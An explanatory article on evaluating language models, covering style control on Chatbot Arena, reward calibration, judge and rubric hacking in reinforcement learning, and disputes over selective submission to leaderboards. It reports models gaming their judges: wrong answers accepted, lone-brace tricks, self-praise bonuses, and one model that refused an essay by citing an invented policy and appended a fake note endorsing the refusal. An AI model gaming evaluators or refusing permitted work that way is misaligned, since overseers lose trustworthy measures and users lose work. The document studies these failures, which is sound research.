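Emojis made almost no difference once the regression included the answer's tone, although they had a small positive effect on the French arena Compar:IA. Cheerful answers gained a little and neutral ones lost a little. Without the formatting features, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.042, so enthusiasm and formatting overlap somewhat. Under the combined control, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose noticeably.

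The default text leaderboard in 2026 is style-controlled, according to the *Chatbot Arena* page on LLM Reference, a benchmark-tracking site. It doesn't appear to control for sentiment, since LMArena's July 2025 release provides only token and formatting counts as inputs for style control.

Arena doesn't apply style control by default on every leaderboard. It publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, but its code, image and video leaderboards only without it. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affects votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, so it made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search while it studied the difference. Comparing a model's scores across these leaderboards can therefore mix style-controlled scores with uncontrolled ones.

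### Correcting a reward model

A leaderboard correction comes too late to affect how a model learns. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, apply a similar correction to the reward model, whose scores guide training. They assume that the reward for an answer $x$ of length $\ell$ is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(\ell)$$

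To estimate the bias, they look at the average reward of answers with about the same length. Their preferred version fits a line through the neighbouring points, giving the nearest ones the most weight. If $\hat r(\ell)$ is the resulting estimate, the corrected difference between two answers is

$$\hat\Delta^* = \big[r(x_1)-r(x_2)\big]-\big[\hat r(\ell_1)-\hat r(\ell_2)\big]$$

Suppose a long answer gets a reward of 1.6 and a short one gets 1.0, and answers of those lengths average 1.5 and 0.8, respectively. The long answer leads by 0.6, but the difference in length alone predicts a lead of 0.7, so the corrected difference is −0.1 and the short answer wins. The method needs no retraining or new labels. Calibrating 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one ordinary processor.

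Huang and colleagues first tested the method on RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. Average accuracy over 33 reward models rose by 3.11 points, with results ranging from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 9. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. Applying the same method to headers, lists and bold text instead of length raised accuracy by 1.86 points. On GPT-4's AlpacaEval verdicts, the method produced a correlation with Arena of 0.974, practically the same as the 0.975 from AlpacaEval's own regression.

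They then trained models on the corrected rewards. For each of about 60,000 requests, a reward model scored five answers, and DPO trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. The table shows one of their four combinations, Llama 3 8B with the reward model FsfairX. The length penalty, a common and simpler method, subtracts a fixed amount per character.

| Rewards used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) | Average on eight benchmarks |
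|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Original | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| With a length penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| Calibrated | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |

Calibration added almost 10 points to the win rate, compared with 8 for the fixed penalty. The penalty is less dependable because reward models use different scales, so no single amount per character suits them all. On AlpacaEval, the reward model Eurus-RM-7b's sensitivity to a request for more or less detail stayed at 37.8% with the penalty but fell to 11.8% with calibration.

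The win rates in the table come from a metric that also removes the effect of length, so the method and its test share an assumption. The eight benchmarks are more independent evidence because they have checkable answers. Ordinary DPO lowered scores on them by 2.2 points, and calibration recovered 1.5 of those points, which suggests that the uncorrected rewards caused part of the drop.

These methods share a strong assumption. Huang and colleagues, for example, suppose that the true reward doesn't depend on length, on average over the dataset. If long answers really are better, the average reward at that length includes their merit, and the method subtracts it. For such cases they offer a constant that removes only part of the estimated bias, but the researcher then has to decide how much of the estimate is really bias. The right amount to remove may also vary with the task. *WorldPM* (2025),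 which studied preference models at increasing training scale, found that the gap between their scores with and without style control widened with scale on subjective tests, but held steady or narrowed in other domains.

### Bias or merit

In the example of the 60% win rate, the extra 200 words could have been padding or warnings as useful as the one about mixing bleach with other cleaners. The regression gives 48% in both cases because the lengths and verdicts would be identical. That score is fairer than 60% if the words were padding, but too low if they were useful warnings.

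Length can be a mediator, a step on the causal path from the model to the verdict. A better model may win because it explains more, which takes more words. Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator and estimate the direct effect of the model with length held fixed. That estimate is useful for comparing two models at equal length, but as a measure of which answers help people more, it leaves out whatever the better model achieved by saying more. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their score makes the simplifying assumption that users want the equal-length comparison.

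Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh in Scale AI's ranking. Voters might favor an answer just because it took longer, which would justify the control. But Scale AI also found that reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts, where the control penalizes time the model spent producing a better answer. MedArena's control for citations may also penalize better answers, since a clinician may have good reason to prefer an answer with sources.

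In Compar:IA's data, Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of −0.98 between a model's average formatting and the change in its rating under style control, with heavy formatters such as Mistral Large losing most. This confirms little, because style control deducts an amount that grows with a model's formatting, which makes a strong correlation nearly automatic. They conclude that style control may be removing a bias or a useful signal of quality, and that their data cannot determine how much of each.

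Confounding is a separate problem, where something else causes both the style and the win. LMSYS gives the example of a model that works through a reasoning question step by step, which makes its answer longer and more likely to be right. The regression's length coefficient would then include the benefit of the reasoning, and the correction would be too large. The correction can instead be too small if a model writes most on the requests it handles worst, because its long answers will lose more often than their length would suggest. AlpacaEval's difficulty term helps somewhat with this, but Arena's original style regression has no equivalent.

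LMSYS called its analysis observational and a first step, and said it wanted to run randomized trials of length and formatting. When LMArena added sentiment eight months later, it repeated that the analysis was observational and said that a positive tone might go along with better answers. Its researchers have argued that deciding what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Publishing both rankings, along with data and code, lets readers apply their own interpretation.

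If the new version beats the old one both with and without the control, greater length probably doesn't fully explain the gain. If it wins only without the control, as in the example, a researcher can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the extra text was worth having, so someone has to read it or test an edited version.

A gain that survives the control isn't necessarily real, because a regression adjusts only for the features in it. AlpacaEval's regression adjusts only for length. Arena's original version adjusts for length and three kinds of markdown, but not for varied vocabulary, which affected Compar:IA's votes more than any formatting feature did. A developer could also benefit from a neat layout by putting section titles in capital letters, which a count of markdown headers would miss.

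All models on an Arena leaderboard share one set of style coefficients, so a single developer can't distort them by truncating answers, as was possible on AlpacaEval. But every model gets the same credit for being brief, regardless of how many votes its brevity lost. A developer can therefore gain points from the style correction by shortening answers wherever that loses fewer votes than the average coefficient implies.

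Dubois and colleagues respond to the complaint about missing features by saying that anyone can add another term to the regression. That works only after somebody has noticed the feature and found a way to count it. When LMArena's researchers added tone, they remarked that recent models had already become more emotionally expressive than their predecessors.

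## What happens when a model is trained against a judge

Unlike correcting a leaderboard, using a judge's score as a training reward changes the models. Judge hacking occurs when models learn to produce answers that the judge overrates. To detect it, researchers need a second, better measure of quality that is not used in training.

### The proxy rises while the reference falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the standard account. Because human labels would have cost too much, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's labels on pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while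 the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model's weights stay fixed. It writes $n$ answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the weights change. For both, the researchers measured how far the answers had drifted from the starting model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

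$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)$ is the probability that the starting model writes answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after optimization. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the optimized model more often writes answers that the starting model rarely would. For best-of-$n$ sampling, it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

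With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the gold score follows two slightly different curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how much optimization helps at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and the second at $\ln d=\alpha/\beta-1$.

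Suppose that $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-$n$ sampling. Picking the best of 4 answers gives a gold score of 0.64. The score peaks at 1.00 with about 147 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000, so nearly all of that extra computation has gone into finding answers that the proxy overrates. These coefficients are invented, but the shape of the curve is well tested. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted their results up to $n=60{,}000$.

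The independent noise in the earlier formula $P=Q+E$ could not make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy scoring answers unlike any it learned from. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score started falling later, and more training data helped too. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little. A model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

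### Tests against an answer key and against people

The gold score in that experiment came from another model. Maths problems with known answers allow a stricter test. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models on grade-school maths. The reward came from a judge that was given the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. Wang designed and directed the study, while Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper. The table shows results on problems held out from training for five of the 12 combinations of model and judge.

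| Trained model | Judge | Correct answers, before and after 150 steps | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | OLMo-2, 1 billion | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

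The early rise in real quality does not appear here. Average accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting value in any of the 12 combinations. For the larger model, the judge caused this, because the same recipe raised accuracy by 5.4 points when the correct answer was used as the reward. The smaller model made no detectable gain even with correct rewards.

The wrong answers that the judges accepted look quite ordinary. In one that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, the model correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then adds them up to 31 instead of 41.

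In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) checked the result with people. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue everyday conversations, using a copy of the same model to judge whether each line matched the meaning and information of what the person had actually said. In an earlier check of the judging, Claude Opus 4.5's scores on these two criteria correlated with human ratings at above 0.5, and the small judge's scores correlated with Claude's about as strongly.

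During training the judge's score rose steadily, and it rose further when the model could reason before answering. Two people then compared 100 lines from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The original model had a win rate of 36.5%, while the judge-trained models won none of their comparisons. The judge had been reliable enough on ordinary lines of dialogue, but training soon produced long lines with repeated affirmations, needless questions and sometimes several alternative replies in brackets.

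### Whether the judge's ability or its lead sets the pace

One view is that how easily a judge can be hacked depends mostly on how much more capable it is than the model being trained, so a clearly more capable judge is safe. The other is that it depends only on the judge's own accuracy. Wang tried to distinguish between these views by comparing judge-model pairs with similar capability gaps but different judges.

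The measure of hacking is the fooled fraction,

$$h=\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_0}{1-\mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

where FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $\mathrm{FPR}_0$ is that share before training. It is 0 if training hasn't changed the judge's error rate and 1 if the judge now accepts every wrong answer. The level that $h$ reached late in training had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its correlation with the judge's lead was only −0.30, which is compatible with no relation at all.

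Speed is harder to explain. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge has a bigger lead over the 0.5-billion model, in both size and skill, than the 7-billion judge has over the 1.5-billion model. If the lead determined the speed, the 3-billion judge should have taken at least as long to fool. Instead, training got halfway to fooling it completely 3.5 times sooner. This is evidence against the lead as the explanation for speed, but with 12 combinations Wang can't formally separate the two explanations for either speed or depth.

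Larger judges were fooled less within each model family, but size alone doesn't make a judge safe. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the fooled fraction was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. A company training its best model may have no stronger model to use as the judge. The study provides little evidence about that case, because only one judge was smaller than the model it trained, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did.

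### Predicting the first loophole

A judge usually has many flaws, and training exploits only some of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked whether a researcher could predict which flaw training would exploit first. They used judges that compare a maths answer with the correct one, and 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept, such as a single opening brace or the phrase "Thought process:" with nothing after it.

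Training can reinforce a worthless answer only if the model produces it and the judge then accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply two rates that anyone can measure before training, and call the result exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times \hat p\times \mathrm{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers per training step (256 in their runs), $\hat p$ is the share of the model's answers that fit the pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. A pattern that makes up 3% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns 4.6 rewards per step. A pattern that makes up 0.5% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns 1.2. Training should therefore find the first pattern sooner, although the second is the worse flaw in the judge.

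Small models rarely write such answers unprompted; the starting model did so in only 19 of 174,760 attempts. The researchers therefore used a short round of fine-tuning to plant the patterns at rates that varied between runs, and recorded their predictions before reinforcement learning began. The model learned to exploit a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to increase sharply was the one with the highest exposure. In only 6 of them was it also the pattern that fooled the judge most often, and in only 2 was it the one the model produced most often. In six further runs with just two planted patterns, exposure correctly predicted the pattern every time.

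A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether training would exploit it. Fine-tuning one judge in the study raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, but also raised the share of problems on which it accepted a lone brace as an answer from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, training exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The reason lies in GRPO, the training algorithm in this and most of the other recent experiments. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to the same request and rewards each one relative to the rest of its group. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers, each accepted answer gets a weight of

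$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The algorithm gives an accepted answer a weight of 1.87 if the judge accepts one answer in five, and 0.66 if it accepts two in three. When a trick works on a hard problem, the answer that uses it is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so the algorithm pushes the model strongly towards the trick. Hard problems are also where a developer most wants a model to improve.

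When Lyu and colleagues rejected the winning pattern by rule and repeated the run, this only delayed the takeover by a different pattern, by 10 steps in one run and 20 in another. Exposure also predicts only the first loophole, and a second pattern that fooled the judge more often sometimes replaced it later. The larger limitation is that someone must list the patterns beforehand. The method would rank a lone brace correctly, but it can't rank a fluent solution with a wrong sum at the end unless someone has thought to count such solutions.

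### Hacking a rubric

A rubric should be harder to exploit than an overall score, because the judge has to check specific criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to the reward. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a bonus for a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, a fixed format or self-praise. The researchers logged the rubric score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the model stopped improving and started collecting bonuses.

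A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. This took from 68 steps for blessings in health advice to 478 for self-praise in an instruction-following task. The delay depended on whether the feature was correlated with good answers early in training. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so training discouraged it while the model was still learning the task. Within each of the two tasks, the features most correlated with good answers were always exploited first. This suggests that length and formatting, which tend to accompany good answers, are especially easy to exploit.

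A real judge's biases aren't labelled, so *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every 25 training steps, it took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the much more accurate GPT-OSS-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

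The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only one of two required conditions, when it implied something without stating it, or when it was merely on the right topic.

However, a better judge can't fix a bad rubric. On the medical questions, the panel compared the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

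The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while under 9% rewarded it for being true or for leaving something out. The rubric for a retirement toast described earlier took off points for an invented fact. Most of these rubrics had no such criterion, so adding more could raise a model's score but not lower it. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation and have not tested it by changing the rubrics. Their panel also consists of models, which have their own biases, although current judges tend to penalize padding.

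### When stronger judges are fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes a case where, unlike in the experiments so far, a stronger judge couldn't detect that something had gone wrong. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used GPT-OSS-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some of the Qwen judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do from the gold judge's reasoning.

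Models trained with non-reasoning judges followed the familiar pattern, ending up with nearly perfect scores from the training judge and poor ones from the gold judge. Using a larger judge, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this. Models trained with reasoning judges appeared to succeed because their scores from the gold judge rose too, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

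The researchers then read the answers. One request was for an essay of at least 350 words on habits to change in order to succeed. The model, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, refused, citing a platform policy against writing essays. It then marked the end of its response and, below the mark, added a note that the refusal had been correct, followed by the text of the policy, which it had made up to fit the request. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them used this strategy. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against it, without success.

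The trick also worked with a judge, a format and a set of requests that were not used in training. On Arena-Hard v2.0's creative writing set, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this small model scored 89.6%, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. A similar model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard set, where o3 scored 86.8%. Those figures include style control, which doesn't adjust for invented policies. Researchers have also obtained high length-controlled win rates by giving the same irrelevant answer to every request.

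GPT-OSS-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another company's judge would not have. The two other models trained the same way, both from the Qwen family, did not score as high on Arena-Hard. Even so, a researcher who followed the usual advice and validated the result with a different judge on a respected benchmark would have reported a very large improvement, when reading a handful of answers would have shown that it wasn't real.

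### How well the remedies work

**Stronger judges** have the most evidence behind them. They reduced hacking on maths within each model family and on rubrics in both subjects. Gandhi and colleagues also report that the tricks their model learned worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, though they give no figures. They did not train with Claude because of its cost and usage limits. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a Claude judge at 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini, and the judge must assess every answer the model writes during training. A stronger judge also does not fix a rubric that leaves out truth and brevity.

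Held-out judges are affordable because they grade only occasional checkpoints. They can show when to stop training, though they don't prevent reward hacking. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model every 20 steps on a different set of questions. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

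A held-out test can reveal a hack only if it is sensitive to that particular hack. In the experiments with planted biases, one model learned to praise itself, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its Arena-Hard score barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5, so Arena-Hard alone would not have revealed the problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They have the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how probable the model finds those same answers without it. The gap between the answers' probabilities with and without the rubric narrows as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The signal can't detect a bad rubric, because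 it measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric it was given.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to drop a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion is rewarded every time. Late in training, this raised Claude's average score on the science questions from 50.4% to 57.4%. The peak rose only from 67.5% to 69.8%, and the score still fell by 16 points afterwards. Dropping criteria is therefore mostly useful when it is unclear when to stop training, since stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have beaten the new method's late average by ten points.

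**Ensembles** combine several judges or reward models. If three judges each accept a bad answer 30% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will accept it only 2.7% of the time. If they all accept the same bad answers, the figure stays at 30%. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists ensembles among the common defences for reward models, but a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues found that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Since judges from different companies share a bias towards formatted text, an ensemble would probably protect better against odd tricks like the lone brace than against length or markdown.

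**Limits on drift** usually take the form of a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that, in their setup, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and didn't improve the score reached at a given divergence. The Meta researchers found that a penalty did not stop models from hacking judges that don't reason, and Gandhi and colleagues' dialogue model hacked its judge despite a small penalty.

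The useful question is how much drift a given judge can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for reward models trained on $M$ comparisons. With a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}$$

The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\ln M$, which supports twice the KL divergence but only 41% more gain. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely fit the dependence on $\ln M$, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model again standing in for people.

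**Length penalties** remove only one known exploit. The calibration method described earlier recovered most of the performance that DPO had lost on tests with checkable answers. But when Gandhi and colleagues added a reward based on length, their model learned other hacks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied DPO and similar methods, found that a length correction did not reduce overoptimization and might make it worse.

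**Fresh human labels** address the cause more directly, because they cover the kinds of answer that the model has learned to write since the last round. If researchers retrain the reward model $k$ times at equal intervals along the way, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of

$$\beta\, d\,\ln k$$

Four rounds would add about $1.4\,\beta d$. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round, which was not tested.

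People can also check the finished model. Gross hacking takes few votes to detect, unlike a small gain. In the dialogue study, a model that had kept the original's 36.5% win rate would have had practically no chance of losing 100 comparisons in a row. A small human check can therefore rule out failures as severe as the invented policies, but it would probably miss a slight loss of accuracy masked by a gain in completeness.

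Automated tools can help people decide where to look for hacking. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares answers from early and late in training, forms a hypothesis about what has changed and narrows down when the change began. It located the start of hacking in all six of their runs, and its better version was off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six.

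In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) suggest looking for loopholes without training. One model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to raise the second model's score from a flawed grader, and any trick it finds tends to appear in the instructions in plain language. In one task, the grader marked answers down when the model admitted their flaws, so the optimizer added an instruction to present everything as valid. Deleting such passages reduced hacking and raised the true score. Reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many model calls. In most runs, the researchers explicitly asked the optimizer to look for exploits. They also chose tasks where the exploit was simple, so subtler ones may be harder to put into words.

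### Gains that people have confirmed

Training on a model's preferences can produce real improvements. In 2023, Google researchers trained a summarizer with preference labels from a language model instead of from people. Human evaluators preferred its summaries to those of the supervised fine-tuned starting model about 70% of the time, and a summarizer trained on human labels did about as well. Summaries are short and the source text is available, so both model judges and people can check them fairly easily.

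The recent evidence is more limited. In the planted-bias experiments, a control run with no bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Mahmoud and colleagues' model also kept improving on HealthBench until the end of training when it had the stronger judge. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but models did the grading, and the panel without rubrics preferred the original model's answers.

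Among the 2026 experiments described here, only Gandhi and colleagues had people compare a judge-trained model's output with an alternative, and the gains there came from training without a judge. They trained the same model to assign a higher probability to what people had actually said. Its win rate against those real lines rose from 36.5% to 47.25%, and to 49.75% when training also rewarded reasoning that made the real line more probable. This method requires a record of good human answers.

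## Private testing and publishing the best score

A developer can raise a model's arena score without training the model to please voters, by testing several variants and publishing only the one that scores highest. The variants may differ in training data, settings or random seed. This practice, called selective submission, rewards luck as well as quality, because every score contains some error and the highest of several is probably an overestimate.

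In 2025, Arena and a group of researchers, some of whom had competed on the site, publicly disagreed about how many points selective submission adds to a model's score. Much of the answer can be worked out with arithmetic.

### The audit of Arena

Arena lets developers test models before release. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site shows an unreleased model under a codename until its rating stabilizes or the developer withdraws it. The site then removes the model and gives the developer the rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports that the site had run more than 300 of these tests and hosted more than 400 public models by the time it had collected 3 million votes.

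*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 developers. Private tests don't appear in Arena's public data, so the researchers looked for them by running a script on the site from January to March 2025. In the 5,864 battles it collected, the script asked the anonymous models who had trained them and voted only for ties. Arena's filters drop such conversations, so the script should not have affected any scores.

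The script found 27 unreleased variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that read images. No academic lab had any. These counts depend on models naming their makers correctly, and 14 models did not identify themselves. The counts also cover the run-up to a major Meta release, Llama 4, so Meta may not test more than its rivals in an ordinary quarter.

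The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in the version presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, adds that the developer with 27 variants then published one model, which placed second. The abstract doesn't name the developer. According to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025), Meta had customized its Llama 4 entry for human preference.

The paper discloses that some of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that had submitted several models to Arena. They began the study after noticing that one of their models, Aya Expanse, rarely appeared in battles. When they asked Arena's organizers about it in November 2024, they learned that some developers were testing many variants privately.

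They also ran two live tests with their own models. In the first, they submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that the copies were identical. In the second, they submitted two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The table gives the scores with the margin of error on each side.

| Test | Higher score | Lower score | Other models in between |
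|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 1069 (±19/23) | 1052 (±21/22) | 4 |
| Different variants | 1097 (±29/25) | 1059 (±18/23) | 9 |

The intervals are wide because each model had relatively few votes, roughly 1,000 by the formula given earlier. If we treat the errors as independent, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about one time in four, so the first result is unremarkable. Selective submission works because of such chance differences, and a developer who published the higher score in that test would have gained four places by luck. The 38-point gap in the second test would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one variant to the other. However, Singh and colleagues describe these scores as the extremes of what the two models obtained, so the true gap may be smaller.

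The researchers also simulated larger numbers of variants, but the paper gives two incompatible figures for the gain. A summary of findings reports about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text and an appendix report about 50 points from 20. The conference abstract and Singh and colleagues' conference slides don't give a size for this gain.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the 100-point figure. It says the original plot simply drew scores from normal distributions with a mean of 1,200 and a variance the researchers chose arbitrarily. Drawing more scores raises the expected maximum by an amount that depends on that variance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* now describes a simulation that generates battles and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them, so the 100-point figure is probably left over from the earlier plot.

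LMArena ran its own simulation of identical variants, starting from real Arena data, and found that publishing the best score produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It adds that this gain shrinks towards zero as new users vote on the published model.

A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the critics mixed up luck in the votes, which more votes remove, with real differences in quality between variants. It does not treat those differences as a problem, because helping developers find their best model is part of what a benchmark is for.

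The two sides also disagreed about access. Singh and colleagues said that an unstated policy favoured a few large companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It pointed out that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere had never tested privately before the period of the study, so its nine tests don't show that smaller developers had known they could test privately. LMArena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that this was not clear in the existing one.

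### The expected maximum of several scores

Suppose that a developer tests $N$ variants and that their measured scores are independent draws from the same distribution, with $F(x)$ the probability that a score is at most $x$. The highest score is at most $x$ only if all $N$ scores are, which has probability $F(x)^N$. From this, Singh and colleagues derive the expected gain from publishing the highest score instead of a random one:

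$$\mathbb{E}[\max] - \mathbb{E}[\text{one score}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-F(x)^N\big)\,dx$$

If $N$ is at least 2 and the scores vary at all, this is positive, because $F^N$ is smaller than $F$ wherever $F$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain is $\sigma e_N$, where

$$e_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

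and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The factor $e_N$ grows slowly. It is 0.56 for 2 variants, 1.54 for 10, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. Singh and colleagues use $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ in its place, which is an upper bound and about a quarter too high at these larger values.

If all the variants are identical, $\sigma$ is the standard error of a score, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 27 then gains about 13 points through luck alone. For 50 variants, the formula gives 14 points, close to LMArena's 11. The upper bound gives 18, the figure in the paper's appendix, so the two sides never disagreed much about how many points luck adds.

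If the variants really differ, their true scores add to the spread. Let the true scores have a standard deviation $\sigma_T$ and the errors a standard deviation $\sigma_E$, independent of each other. The best variant's expected lead over the average is then

$$e_N\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

The real share of this lead is $\sigma_T^2/(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2)$, by the same formula that earlier gave the expected quality of an answer with a given proxy score. With $\sigma_T=20$, a value Singh and colleagues use as an illustration, and $\sigma_E=6.3$, the real share is 91%.

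| Variants tested | Gain if all are identical | Gain if true scores vary by 20 points | Real part of that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 29 |
| 20 | 12 | 39 | 36 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 38 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 43 |

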